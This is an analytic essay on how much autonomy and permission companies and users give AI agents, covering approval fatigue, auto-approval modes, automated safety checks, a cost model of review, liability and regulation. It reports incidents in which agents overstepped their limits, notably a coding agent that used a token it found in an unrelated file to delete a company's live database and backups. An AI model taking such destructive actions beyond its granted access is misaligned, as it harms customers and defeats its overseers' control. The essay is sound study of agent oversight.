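In 2025, companies that used agents mostly gave them little autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Among the 31 who described how they evaluated agents, 74% relied on people to check the output.

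Limiting an agent's steps doesn't necessarily prevent risky actions. The online shop's agent can read an error report, search the code, edit a file, run the tests and release the repair to the live site in five steps. Whether it can do harm depends more on its permissions than on the number of steps it can take.

Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restricted their agents' permissions too. One agent could investigate faults and write reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Other teams made agents work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, until the agents' changes passed automated checks. Another team gave its agent only the access its user already had. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the sequence of tasks in advance, and the only team that let an agent explore freely confined it to a sandbox.

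These teams had time to wait for people. Two-thirds of survey respondents could accept response times of minutes or longer, and the agents were often much faster than the people who previously did the work. This tolerance for delay keeps c low in the cost model.

The teams' reasons for caution may not last. In the survey, 38% named technical performance, including reliability, as their top development challenge, and only 3% named governance. Interviewed teams put correctness ahead of security, even though 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. If companies restrict agents mainly because the agents make mistakes, they will have less reason to do so as the mistakes become rarer, even if the agents are still insecure.

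Companies that make embedded software, which runs inside machines, are also building checks. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) describes feeding compiler errors back to agents so they can correct their code, using AI to write and run tests, and controlling access to data. The companies also keep records that let them reproduce AI output years later, since some of their products need safety certification or ten years of support.

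Whether AI pays can depend on how well a company checks its software changes. A Google Cloud survey (2025) found that software teams using more AI tended to have less stable releases. Google Cloud concludes that more changes lead to instability unless teams have strong automated tests, fast feedback and good version control, which lets them undo changes. Teams held back by slow processes and tightly connected systems saw little or no benefit from AI.

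The table sorts the changes by their effect on oversight.

| Change | Example | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Embedded software companies | Catches some mistakes before the work takes effect |
| Read-only access, sandboxes and limited credentials | Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues | Limits the damage an agent can do |
| Version control | Software teams surveyed by Google Cloud | Lets people undo a bad change |
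| Records of AI output | Embedded software companies | Helps people trace a mistake later |
| Performance measures for each process | Freeport-McMoRan | Reveals poor results, often after the work takes effect |
| Letting routine work through automatically | A Genpact unit in which about 40% of accounting entries need no manual intervention | Removes human approval, though automated checks may replace it |
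| Dropping monitoring routines | Older factories | Makes people less likely to notice problems |

Companies appear to have added more checks than they removed, at least in 2025. But teams with good controls may have been more willing to give interviews, and few companies would announce that they had stopped checking something important. Some approvals also matter little. For example, Fortune (2025) reports that the property company JLL has an agent that can adjust a building's temperature automatically after a tenant complains, and a wrong temperature setting is easy to notice and reverse.

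### Better checks can lead to less review

A project at OpenAI shows how a company can build checks first and remove approvals later. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that used Codex to write an entire software product, starting in August 2025. Early progress was slower than the engineers expected because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. They then gave each agent its own isolated copy of the product, with searchable logs, and added automated rules about how parts of the program could connect.

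After five months, the program had about a million lines of code, added through roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. By then agents reviewed one another's work, human review was optional, and agents often merged their own changes into the main program. Some agents worked alone for more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

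Full human review would have taken most of the engineers' day. They averaged 3.5 pull requests each per working day, with about 670 lines per pull request. At 400 lines an hour, the rate assumed earlier for GitHub, each engineer would have spent nearly six hours a day reading code.

At one stage the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code that the automated checks had missed. It then wrote its standards into automated rules and had agents look for violations and propose fixes, most of which engineers could review in under a minute. Lopopolo warns that other teams should not expect the same results without similar investment, and that nobody yet knows how well such a program will remain coherent over several years.

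The same thing happens in the cost model. Suppose the online shop leaves a third of its agent's actions unreviewed, which is the cheapest choice at the model's starting values. If better tests then halve the expected harm h from 0.6 to 0.3, the cheapest choice is to review nothing, at 0.60 per action instead of 0.93. If the tests cost as much as 50,000 reviews, they pay for themselves in about two years when the agent takes 1,500 actions a week, and in about one year when it takes 3,000. Companies that use agents heavily therefore have more reason to build good tests.

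But total harm can rise even though each action has become safer.

| Arrangement | Share of actions unreviewed | Harm per action | Total cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tests | 33% | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| New tests, same amount of review | 33% | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| New tests, no review | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the shop kept its old level of review, the tests would halve the harm. But the shop saves more by dropping review, so the harm more than doubles instead. The tests would have to cut h by more than three-quarters, to below about 0.13, for full autonomy to do less harm than the original arrangement. Investment in checking therefore delays autonomous deployment while the company builds the checks, then makes it more attractive. The result is safer only if the better checks prevent more harm than the relaxed review adds.

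A company doesn't have to review less when its checks improve. *Harness Engineering*, published on the software developer Martin Fowler's website as a commentary on Lopopolo's account, argues that good automated checks should direct people's attention to where it matters and don't have to eliminate it.

Lopopolo justifies the light review by arguing that mistakes are easy to fix, while waiting for review slows the work. That was reasonable for a trial product whose users were mostly OpenAI employees, but it would be a poor reason to let an agent pay suppliers without review.

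## Whether people give agents wider permissions over time

OpenAI's engineers built automated checks before they stopped reading every change to their program. Many Claude Code users have loosened their control without building such checks, according to two datasets that Anthropic published in 2026. The February dataset compares new users with experienced ones, and the August dataset covers how people respond when the agent asks for approval. Both are better evidence about autonomy than about permissions, because they mostly record whether people approve an agent's actions, not which systems it can reach.

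### New and experienced users

For the February study, Anthropic analysed complete Claude Code sessions, including the points where users approved or interrupted the agent's work. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The API data cover many more kinds of work, but Anthropic could not link one action to the next. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept staff from reading them.

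At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, and users could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions.

The difference between new and experienced users may overstate how much any one person changed. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Comparing their first 50 sessions with their later ones would show how much they changed as they gained experience.

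Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns (a turn runs from the user's instruction until Claude stops), and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

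Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason and found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share were the same for new and experienced users, interruptions to inform or correct Claude would rise from 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

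The two trends don't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt. Interrupting also works only if the agent's mistake takes time to do harm. An engineer at the online shop can stop an agent halfway through a bad repair, but can't take back an email it has already sent to a customer.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, Claude offered a choice of approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. These stops help when the agent is unsure, but they don't protect against mistakes it makes confidently.

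### What agents do without a person

In the API data, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73%, a person appeared to be involved in some way, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude had sometimes reported that a person was involved when none was, but when it reported that no one was involved, it was nearly always right. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

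People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This fits the cost model, since approving every step takes more time when there are more steps. But this compares different tasks at one point in time, so it doesn't show that involvement is falling.

Even if only 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, that can be a lot of actions. If the shop's agent takes 1,500 actions a week, 12 would be irreversible. If people were involved in 73% of those, about three a week would take effect with no one involved.

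The share of actions that are irreversible can also understate the share of agents that take such actions. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 edits that engineers can undo, while a customer-service agent looks up three orders and sends one email. About 0.5% of the actions are irreversible, but half the agents have taken an irreversible action. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of Anthropic's sample, and coding agents often make long series of edits.

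Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Releasing fixes to live web applications, as the shop's agent does, averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests. The scores are only rough guides. Unsupervised cryptocurrency trading scored just 2.2 for risk, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

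### Deployment overhang

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a deployment overhang. If it is right, autonomy could rise quickly without any improvement in the models. The Decoder notes that OpenAI makes similar claims, as does Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. All three companies gain if customers use AI more.

Part of Anthropic's evidence is the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that the older models could already have worked for longer. But the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the trend reflects a few ambitious uses rather than typical use. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after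 mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

Anthropic also reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that people can intervene less and still get better results. It doesn't show that the agent could already handle more freedom than staff gave it, because the same pattern would appear if staff gave it more freedom only as it improved.

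METR, an AI evaluator, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR measures how long a person would need and an agent may work much faster.

A success rate of one half is also too low for most unreviewed work. If the chance of failure is the same for each minute of human work in a task, a model that succeeds on half of tasks that take a person five hours would succeed on 87% of one-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. A company that needs 99% of repairs to be right would have far less unused autonomy than the five-hour figure suggests.

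A better test is to give agents more autonomy and see whether their results remain as good. In coding, people who use auto mode produce more, which suggests that approvals were holding agents back, though the difference may partly reflect who chose the setting. In Epoch AI's November tests of office work, even much newer models fell short of the standard for an employee. The case that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them is therefore strongest in software, where tests and later review can catch mistakes, and weak for work that people have to judge.

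### Why people approve almost everything

By August, Anthropic had evidence that users often approved Claude Code's requests with little scrutiny. Users approved 97% of single requests, but that rate is weak evidence by itself. An automated reviewer that OpenAI built for its agent Codex approved about 99% of the requests it judged (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

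In June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had avoided some permission requests by writing a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were probably much broader than users needed. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a common language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules, so the share of active users with such broad rules could be about 48% or about 24%.

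Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off entirely. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command that began with the word "python". They also report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits.

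Rules that automatically approve an agent's actions widen its permissions as well as its autonomy. Someone tired of repeatedly approving a harmless Python script may write a rule that covers every Python script, including one that deletes files. The user saves a few seconds at each request and may never think about the rule again.

The business software company Gusto adopted auto mode because this sort of fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. In the cost model, fatigue is part of c, the cost of review. People can feel this fatigue every few minutes, but they may have no idea how much harm a review prevents.

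### People against an automated check

In Anthropic's trial, an outside company recorded how each of 1,053 paid testers responded to one dangerous command. Anthropic then tested its automated check on the same commands.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
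| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both human approval and the automated check would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone, raising the share stopped from 89% to 89.6%. People who review this carelessly therefore add almost nothing to a good automated check.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after at least 50 requests. This looks like fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers.

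However, fatigue within a session accounts for few of the failures. If the testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, preventing only 36 of the 910 wrong approvals. Most people approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests, perhaps because they didn't understand it or had already learned to click through such messages elsewhere. Shorter sessions or regular breaks would not prevent these early approvals.

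The artificial setting limits what the trial can show about engineers at work. The testers had none of their own work at stake, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but it covers only sessions flagged by its safety systems. Of these, 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode involved serious unrequested harm. The lower rate in auto mode may not mean less harm overall, because the systems may flag more sessions in that mode. For example, if people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, Anthropic's rates would give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. To rule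 out this possibility, Anthropic would need to report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged, or examine a random sample of all sessions.

Outside researchers have since found failures in the automated check. The trial is still good evidence that routine human approval can be very weak protection, but poorer evidence of how safe the automated check is as a replacement.

### When the developer changes the default

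Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode, an approvals setting, as an optional preview in March. Anthropic made it available to all users in July and the default for new sessions on several plans in August. In October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic also stopped charging users on the affected plans for the computing that the new setting's automated check uses, and asked some people who had chosen a different default whether they wanted to switch. Users could still go back to approving actions themselves.

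A new default can raise autonomy much faster than experience does. In the February data, the share of sessions with full automatic approval was about 20 percentage points higher among people with 750 sessions than among beginners. In June, a quarter of sessions already began without approval requests. If half of the other sessions moved to auto mode and stayed there, the share without routine human approval would rise from 25% to 62.5% almost at once. Anthropic published its figures before the default changed, so they do not show how many users kept the new setting.

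In companies, one person can decide for everyone how much permission agents get. Garner Health, a health technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic gave administrators on its Enterprise plan time to review the change and promised to notify them before making auto mode the default.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its automated review began as an additional option in Codex, and by late April it accounted for most of the text that staff generated with the desktop version. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI:

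| Arrangement | Actions that run without asking anyone | Requests to the automated reviewer | Requests to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 9,280 | 0 | 720 |
| Automated review | 9,280 | 720 | 3 |

Even under manual approval, the agent took about 93% of its actions without asking, because they stayed within a restricted area of the computer. The other 720 actions reached outside that area, where mistakes can do more damage. Automated review raised the share taken without asking to more than 99.9%, and the increase came from these riskier actions.

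Developers sometimes withhold wider permissions too. Hall, a journalist at 9to5Mac, reports that OpenAI at one point kept its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 out of automatic approval as a precaution.

### Agents with access to email and money

People who have never written code now face the same choices with personal agents. Meta's Muse can send emails, order groceries and book appointments, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Users have had it cancel forgotten subscriptions and negotiate a lower internet bill. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September, do similar work. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar.

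Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, were rare in Anthropic's API data, but consumer agents that handle email specialise in this kind of work. They also need wide access to be useful. A consumer can connect an email account in minutes, while a company may take months to connect an agent to its old systems.

Users can give agents wide access without giving them high autonomy. Ortiz (2026) explains in *Dots opens up* that dots can sign in to websites with stored passwords, but users approve purchases made through ChatGPT's Wallet feature. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent finds that a television has become $300 cheaper since the user bought it, but starts a refund request only once the user approves.

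Users can loosen these limits in small steps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options that range from asking before the agent reads or changes anything, through letting it read freely, to approving low-risk actions automatically. Someone who starts with the strictest setting and tires of approval requests can choose a looser one without connecting any new accounts. Anthropic's data suggest that many people will loosen their settings, although programmers may be more comfortable with automation than other users.

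Businesses face a similar choice. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change something require human approval by default, but the agent's builder can alter this setting. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that D, the company's agents, called Dots, were available by default to eligible organisations from 18 November unless an administrator opted out. This gave many employees access to an agent but left them to decide what it could do on its own.

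OpenAI widened access to Dots for reasons that had little to do with measured gains to users. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Ortiz that the company had limited the launch to an expensive plan because Dots needed so much computing power and because it wanted to learn how people used them. Nine weeks later, more efficient models let OpenAI offer Dots on a cheaper plan at no extra cost. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the move as competition with Meta. Meta's share price had risen nearly 25% within weeks of Muse's release, possibly because investors expected returns from it, although other news could also have moved the price.

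Even when a user gives an agent permission to act online, others can block it. Amazon blocked Muse from its website and told users that its terms did not allow "unauthorized AI". Amazon may have wanted to protect its own business as well as its customers.

Security specialists have criticised how much access Muse needs. Patrick Wardle, who co-founded an Apple device security nonprofit, advised people not to install it because malicious software could exploit that access. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied to such worries in general terms, saying that Muse stores passwords and card details where the agent cannot read them. That protects the details from being copied, but an agent that can use a card can still buy the wrong thing.

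### What widens permissions, and what happens to oversight

Measured gains seem to play a small part in users' decisions to widen an agent's permissions. Someone who has run hundreds of sessions knows roughly how often the agent gets ordinary work right, and may reasonably trust it more. But few people compare its output with and without approval requests before they write a broad permission rule or turn the requests off. They widen permissions at least partly because the requests are annoying, so low returns to the company as a whole may not stop them.

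Gains may matter more to developers than to their customers. When Anthropic changed the default, it cited higher output among people using auto mode as well as its safety tests. A developer can therefore raise autonomy for thousands of customers based on an estimated gain, even if those customers haven't measured any gain themselves. This somewhat supports the view that high returns will reduce human review, but the developer makes the decision, and its return includes what customers spend on AI.

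Human review of individual actions is clearly shrinking in Claude Code and Codex, but whether oversight as a whole is getting weaker depends on what replaces that review. Suppose a quarter of sessions have no approval requests, and in the rest people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's trial. About 90% of dangerous commands would then go ahead, compared with 11% if every session used the automated check. Agents using the automated check would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to go ahead.

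The result could reverse for mistakes that look like ordinary work. If the shop's engineers noticed a third of the wrong refunds in the sessions they checked, because they know the customers, but left a quarter of sessions unchecked, three-quarters of wrong refunds would go out under the old arrangement. If the automated check covered every session but noticed only a tenth of wrong refunds, nine-tenths would go out under the new one. These figures are invented, and Anthropic's trial did not test mistakes of this kind.

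In programming, reviewing finished work could make up for approving fewer steps, because engineers can still read a change before they release it. When a personal agent sends a message or pays a bill, there is often nothing to review until the action has taken effect. Moving from approval to monitoring there removes the last chance to prevent a mistake, though the recipient may be willing to reverse it.

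## Who bears the cost when an agent does harm

If an agent makes a mistake that nobody can reverse, and the loss falls on customers or strangers, the company that dropped the approval step keeps the savings without bearing the loss. The cost model can show how this changes the company's choice.

### When a company pays for only part of the harm

Let s be the share of the harm that comes back to the company, for instance through refunds, lost business or court awards. The company then acts as if the harm from an unreviewed action were sh instead of h, and its cheapest level of autonomy is

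a = (c − sh)/(2βsh)

In the starting case (c = 1, h = 0.6, β = 1), total cost is lowest when autonomy is one third, at 0.93 per action. If the online shop bears only half the harm, h is 0.3 for the shop. The formula then gives an autonomy of 1.17, which is above the maximum of 1, so the shop reviews nothing and the total cost rises to 1.20 per action.

| Share of harm the shop pays for | Autonomy it chooses | Cost to the shop | Cost to others | Total cost |
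|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 75% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

Liability can therefore compensate victims without making the company more careful. Raising the shop's share from 25% to 50% gives more money to the people it harmed, but the shop still reviews nothing. It starts to review some actions only when its share passes about 56%. Above that point, the avoidable cost falls quickly, and a share of 75% removes more than four-fifths of it.

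It may be hard to make the shop bear 56% of the harm. Suppose a fifth of the harm falls on the shop directly and the rest on outsiders. The shop would then review nothing unless the outsiders recovered more than 44% of their losses from it. To recover a loss, they have to notice it, trace it to the shop, prove their case and collect the money. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, they recover only 41%.

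A company that bears only part of the harm also has less reason to spend on safeguards. Darapaneni and colleagues use Gordon and Loeb's result from information security that, under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. If an agent's expected harm is $1 million a year, a company that bears all of it would spend at most about $370,000 on prevention, while one that bears $300,000 of it would spend at most about $111,000.

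### Who paid for recent failures

In late April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the agent hit a credentials problem while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the live data and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

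PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token for routine work on web domains and didn't know it could also delete live data.

Some of the harm fell on PocketOS's customers, who had no say in how it used the agent. Particle News reports that rental businesses had to piece together their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that customers can now undo any deletion for 48 hours, including those that software requests directly. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway is also reassessing how precisely customers can restrict a token's permissions. These changes reduce the expected harm h for all of Railway's customers, even if none of them reviews more of what their agents do.

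Amazon had a smaller failure in December 2025 involving its own coding agent, Kiro. The failure interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, for a reported 13 hours (Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). Amazon blames user error, not AI. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about the problem.

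An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since required peer review for production access but, according to The Stack, did not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Amazon's retail business also made junior and mid-level engineers get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

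In a third case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, destroying months of work (Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). The people making the show presumably bore most of the loss.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. These cases cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents were in use and companies have little reason to publicise failures that outsiders can't see. Cyera also sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such failures.

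### Claims against the company that used the agent

Courts have shown little sympathy for companies that blame their software. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the case of Jake Moffatt, who asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

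*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users can check the answers themselves. The case concerned false statements, not actions by agents. But according to Brinsa, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

Even victims with a valid legal claim may recover little. Moffatt was awarded about C$812, including interest and fees, and many people would not go to a tribunal for that. If the shop's agent overcharges 10,000 customers by $20 each, it does $200,000 of harm, but each customer has too little at stake to sue alone. Contracts can also limit recovery, because software suppliers commonly cap their liability at roughly what the customer has paid them. People with no contract usually have to rely on negligence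 law, under which many courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

Negligence law makes a company pay for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether that is adequate if reasonable care still leaves a risk to others. Suppose all the harm falls on outsiders, and a court considers it reasonable for a company to review two-thirds of its agent's actions. If the company does so, it spends 0.67 per action on review and pays nothing for the 0.27 of harm that remains. If it reviews less, it is liable for all the harm, and its costs exceed 0.93. The company therefore chooses the right level of autonomy, but its victims bear the remaining harm.

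The shop may also use the agent too much. If each action is worth 0.80, the shop gains 0.13 per action while society as a whole, including the shop, loses 0.13. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. The shop would then choose the same level of autonomy but stop using the agent for that work.

Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. If they usually do, negligence law will work much like strict liability in practice.

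Victims also have to show whose fault the harm was. In the example of the purchasing agent that placed forty overpriced orders, Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the supplier's web page, the AI model, the agent's authority and the monthly review all contributed. They argue that liability can work only if a record links data to decisions and actions. The company that used the agent usually holds that record, so it may prefer to keep a poor one.

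Chains of agents make harm harder to trace. If each handover preserves the user's intent 97% of the time, a chain of five handovers loses it about 14% of the time, possibly without an obvious mistake at any one of them.

### Whether the developer or the user of the agent should pay

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for "the creators" to be liable for what they build. But it is unclear whether the developer of a model or the business that used it would be liable under US law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The main US hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that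 would be a crime if a person did it, and no one would be liable.

Two proposals in Congress focus on developers. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer that did not reasonably restrict its models' ability to hack would be liable. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

Making developers pay for harm would not necessarily make their customers more careful. If Anthropic or OpenAI covered the cost of claims by raising prices equally for every business, a business that skipped review would pay the same price as one that did it. Developers could respond more usefully by charging more for risky uses or changing what their agents can do by default. Defaults may matter most, since developers have already used them to change how much review thousands of customers do.

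### Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive

Insurance spreads a loss that could ruin one company, but it can also make the company less careful. If the shop pays a fixed premium and the insurer covers all harm, leaving an action unreviewed costs the shop nothing. The shop will then review nothing, and an insurer that expects this has to charge at least 1.20 per action to cover the claims. The insurer could instead require the shop to review two-thirds of actions and charge 0.27, which would lower the shop's total cost to 0.93. The shop would accept, but the arrangement works only if the insurer can check that the shop does the reviews.

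Some insurers are instead withdrawing from the risk. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the company to pay for the harm, which encourages care only if the company can afford to pay. If one action in 100,000 does damage equal to the cost of 60,000 reviews, but the shop's assets would cover only 20,000 reviews, the shop can lose at most a third of that amount. It therefore acts as if h were 0.2 instead of 0.6 and reviews nothing. If the damage occurs, its victims have neither an insurer nor a solvent company to claim from.

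Some insurers are selling cover designed for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began linking insurance for agents to audits against a safety standard. Audits could give insurers the information they need to charge careful companies less. But insurers normally set prices using records of past claims, and few such records exist for agents.

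### Legal duties to keep people in charge

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, even if they have done no harm. Developers must design these systems so that people can intervene or stop them. Companies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every action, and the shop's repair agent would probably not count as high-risk.

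The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, the duties will not bind companies for at least about another year.

How well such duties work depends on enforcement. In a simple model that Darapaneni and colleagues apply to India's data protection law, a company complies when

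k < ρ(F + L)

A company complies when complying costs less than the expected penalty. That penalty is the fine plus the damage to the company's reputation, multiplied by the chance that a breach occurs and the authorities detect and punish it. If complying costs 10, the fine is 250 and the reputational damage is 100, the company complies as long as that chance is above 2.9%. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that, with fines that large, better detection matters more than a bigger fine. Poor oversight may be hard to detect, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it can leave the same records as a careful one.

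A duty to review every action can do better than weak liability, but only if reviewers stop enough of the harm. In the starting case, the duty would cost 1.00 per action, compared with 1.20 when the shop bears half the harm. But if reviewers stopped only 13.6% of the harm, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the total would be 1.52. Reviewing everything beats reviewing nothing only if reviewers stop at least two-thirds of the harm.

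Guidance from security agencies is stricter than the AI Act in some ways, but it is voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also say that people should approve actions where mistakes would be serious, such as deleting critical records, and that the agent should not decide when it needs approval. They recommend that organisations widen autonomy in steps and reduce it after failures.

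CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and other agencies present these points as recommendations and accept that following them may reduce returns (CISA 2026). They advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). A company that expects large returns has little direct reason to do so. But the guidance could affect what the company pays after an accident, because a victim's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The agencies warn against the kind of access that PocketOS's token gave an agent, which allowed it to delete live data and backups.

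### California's freeway ban on Waymo

California restricted Waymo's driverless cars over incidents that, according to Waymo, caused no collisions or injuries. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the cars off freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" there (ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026)). Three cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were attempting a blockade.

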